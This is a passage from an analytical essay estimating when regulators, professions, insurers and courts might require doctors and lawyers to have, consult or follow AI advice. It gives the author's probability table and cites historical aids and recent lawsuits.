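Traders on the same site thought AI was far more likely to become good enough, giving a 75 per cent chance to Manifold's *AI that diagnoses patients better than an average doctor prior to 2030*. In *When will a medical AI bot be authorized*, they gave only a 15 per cent chance that a major regulator would let AI diagnose alone before 2028, and a 53 per cent chance that this would happen after 2032. Both markets were small, but the gap between them matches the histories, in which decades often passed between proof that an aid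 was accurate and a requirement to use it.

### Estimates for AI

The estimates in the table are the author's judgment, based on the historical rates and adjusted for the ways AI differs. The third column covers one decision, in either the United States or England, for which good trials already favour AI, such as reading screening mammograms. The last column gives likely dates for the first known penalty for refusing AI advice on any decision in American or British medicine or law. Each range with both a start and an end date should have about a two-in-three chance of being right.

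| Enforcer | Duty | Chance by the end of 2036, for one decision | First penalty anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority or buyer | Have | 25–50% | 2027–2031 |
| | Consult | 20–40% | 2027–2032 |
| | Follow | 5–15% | 2030–2040 |
| Profession | Have | 10–25% | 2029–2036 |
| | Consult | 10–20% | 2029–2037 |
| | Follow | 1–5% | After 2036, if ever |
| Negligence court | Have | 5–15% | 2030–2040 |
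| | Consult | 8–20% | 2030–2038 |
| | Follow a warning | 10–25% | 2028–2035 |

Central authorities and buyers made eight of the thirteen earlier aids obligatory, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an aid becoming obligatory within ten years. The chance should be somewhat higher for AI, because a hospital group can switch it on everywhere at once and gains from the labour it saves. Thousands of buyers could also make AI a condition of a contract, so the first penalty for not using it could come soon. The most likely one is a client refusing to pay a lawyer for hours that AI would have saved.

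A duty to follow AI is less likely, partly because laws in California, Illinois and the European Union require human decisions. But one could develop almost unnoticed. If a national screening programme adopted the Swedish trial's method, its radiologists would follow AI on whether a mammogram needs a second reader, even though no one had ordered them to defer.

The oximeter was the only earlier aid that a profession made obligatory, and by then almost every anaesthetist was using it. By contrast, few American doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in early 2026. Medical societies also have to decide which version of AI to endorse, and a European society of breast radiologists has told its members that they may overrule AI without giving reasons. Cheap tools and fast adoption justify a figure higher than the historical 4 per cent, but not much higher.

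Negligence courts may take the duties in the opposite order, expecting doctors to heed the software before expecting hospitals to buy it. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the warning is on record, and mock juries already side with the patient more often in that situation. A patient whose hospital never bought the software has much less evidence. The collision rule on radar likewise applies only to ships that have radar.

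The table's figure for courts covers only warnings to investigate further. The chance that by 2036 a court will penalise a doctor for refusing AI advice to do less, or to try an unfamiliar treatment, is probably below 5 per cent. The first verdict against a doctor for overriding AI could be hard to recognise, because juries don't have to explain their decisions and might blame a radiologist for misreading a scan whether or not AI had flagged it.

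### What would move the dates

A national guideline would make the most difference. Results from England's large breast-screening trial are unlikely before about 2030. If they are good and the health service requires AI, English radiologists could have a duty to consult it within a year or two, and a hospital without it would struggle to defend that choice. If the results are poor, that duty is unlikely before 2036. The guideline's wording would also matter, because the anaesthetists' "standards" carried more weight in court than the obstetricians' guidance.

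An insurer could push doctors to use AI sooner than a medical society could. Harvard's anaesthetists paid lower malpractice premiums after they adopted monitoring standards. If an insurer offered a similar discount to doctors who used AI, those who didn't would pay more even before any patient sued. A policy that excluded claims caused by AI would instead discourage doctors from using it.

An appeals court ruling would matter more than a jury's verdict because lower courts have to follow it. The American restatement of malpractice law makes such a ruling somewhat easier by giving less weight to customary medical practice. But a ruling that went too far beyond what doctors already do could provoke legislators, as the eye-pressure case did in Washington State within a year.

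Legislators may act first. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield doctors who use AI products as intended. Together with the association's policy that whoever requires an AI product should be responsible for its errors, such laws would probably make using AI customary sooner but delay a mandate. At present, developers can sometimes leave the risk with doctors. In an Alabama case over a death, the maker of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to the doctor.

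Past disasters have affected when aids became obligatory, but the effect depends on whether people had ignored the aid or followed it. The Überlingen collision led to a stricter duty to follow collision alerts because one crew had flown against its alert. A publicised death after a doctor dismissed a correct AI warning might have a similar effect, while a death caused by following AI would work against such a duty.

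Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, has already brought a case of that second kind. In July 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that months of medical guidance from ChatGPT had delayed his treatment for a blockage in the arteries of his lungs and nearly killed him (Medical Economics, 2026). He wants the court to suspend the company's health service until independent assessors have checked its safety. If he wins, professional bodies will probably be slower to tell their members to rely on such tools, and a doctor accused of ignoring one can cite his case.
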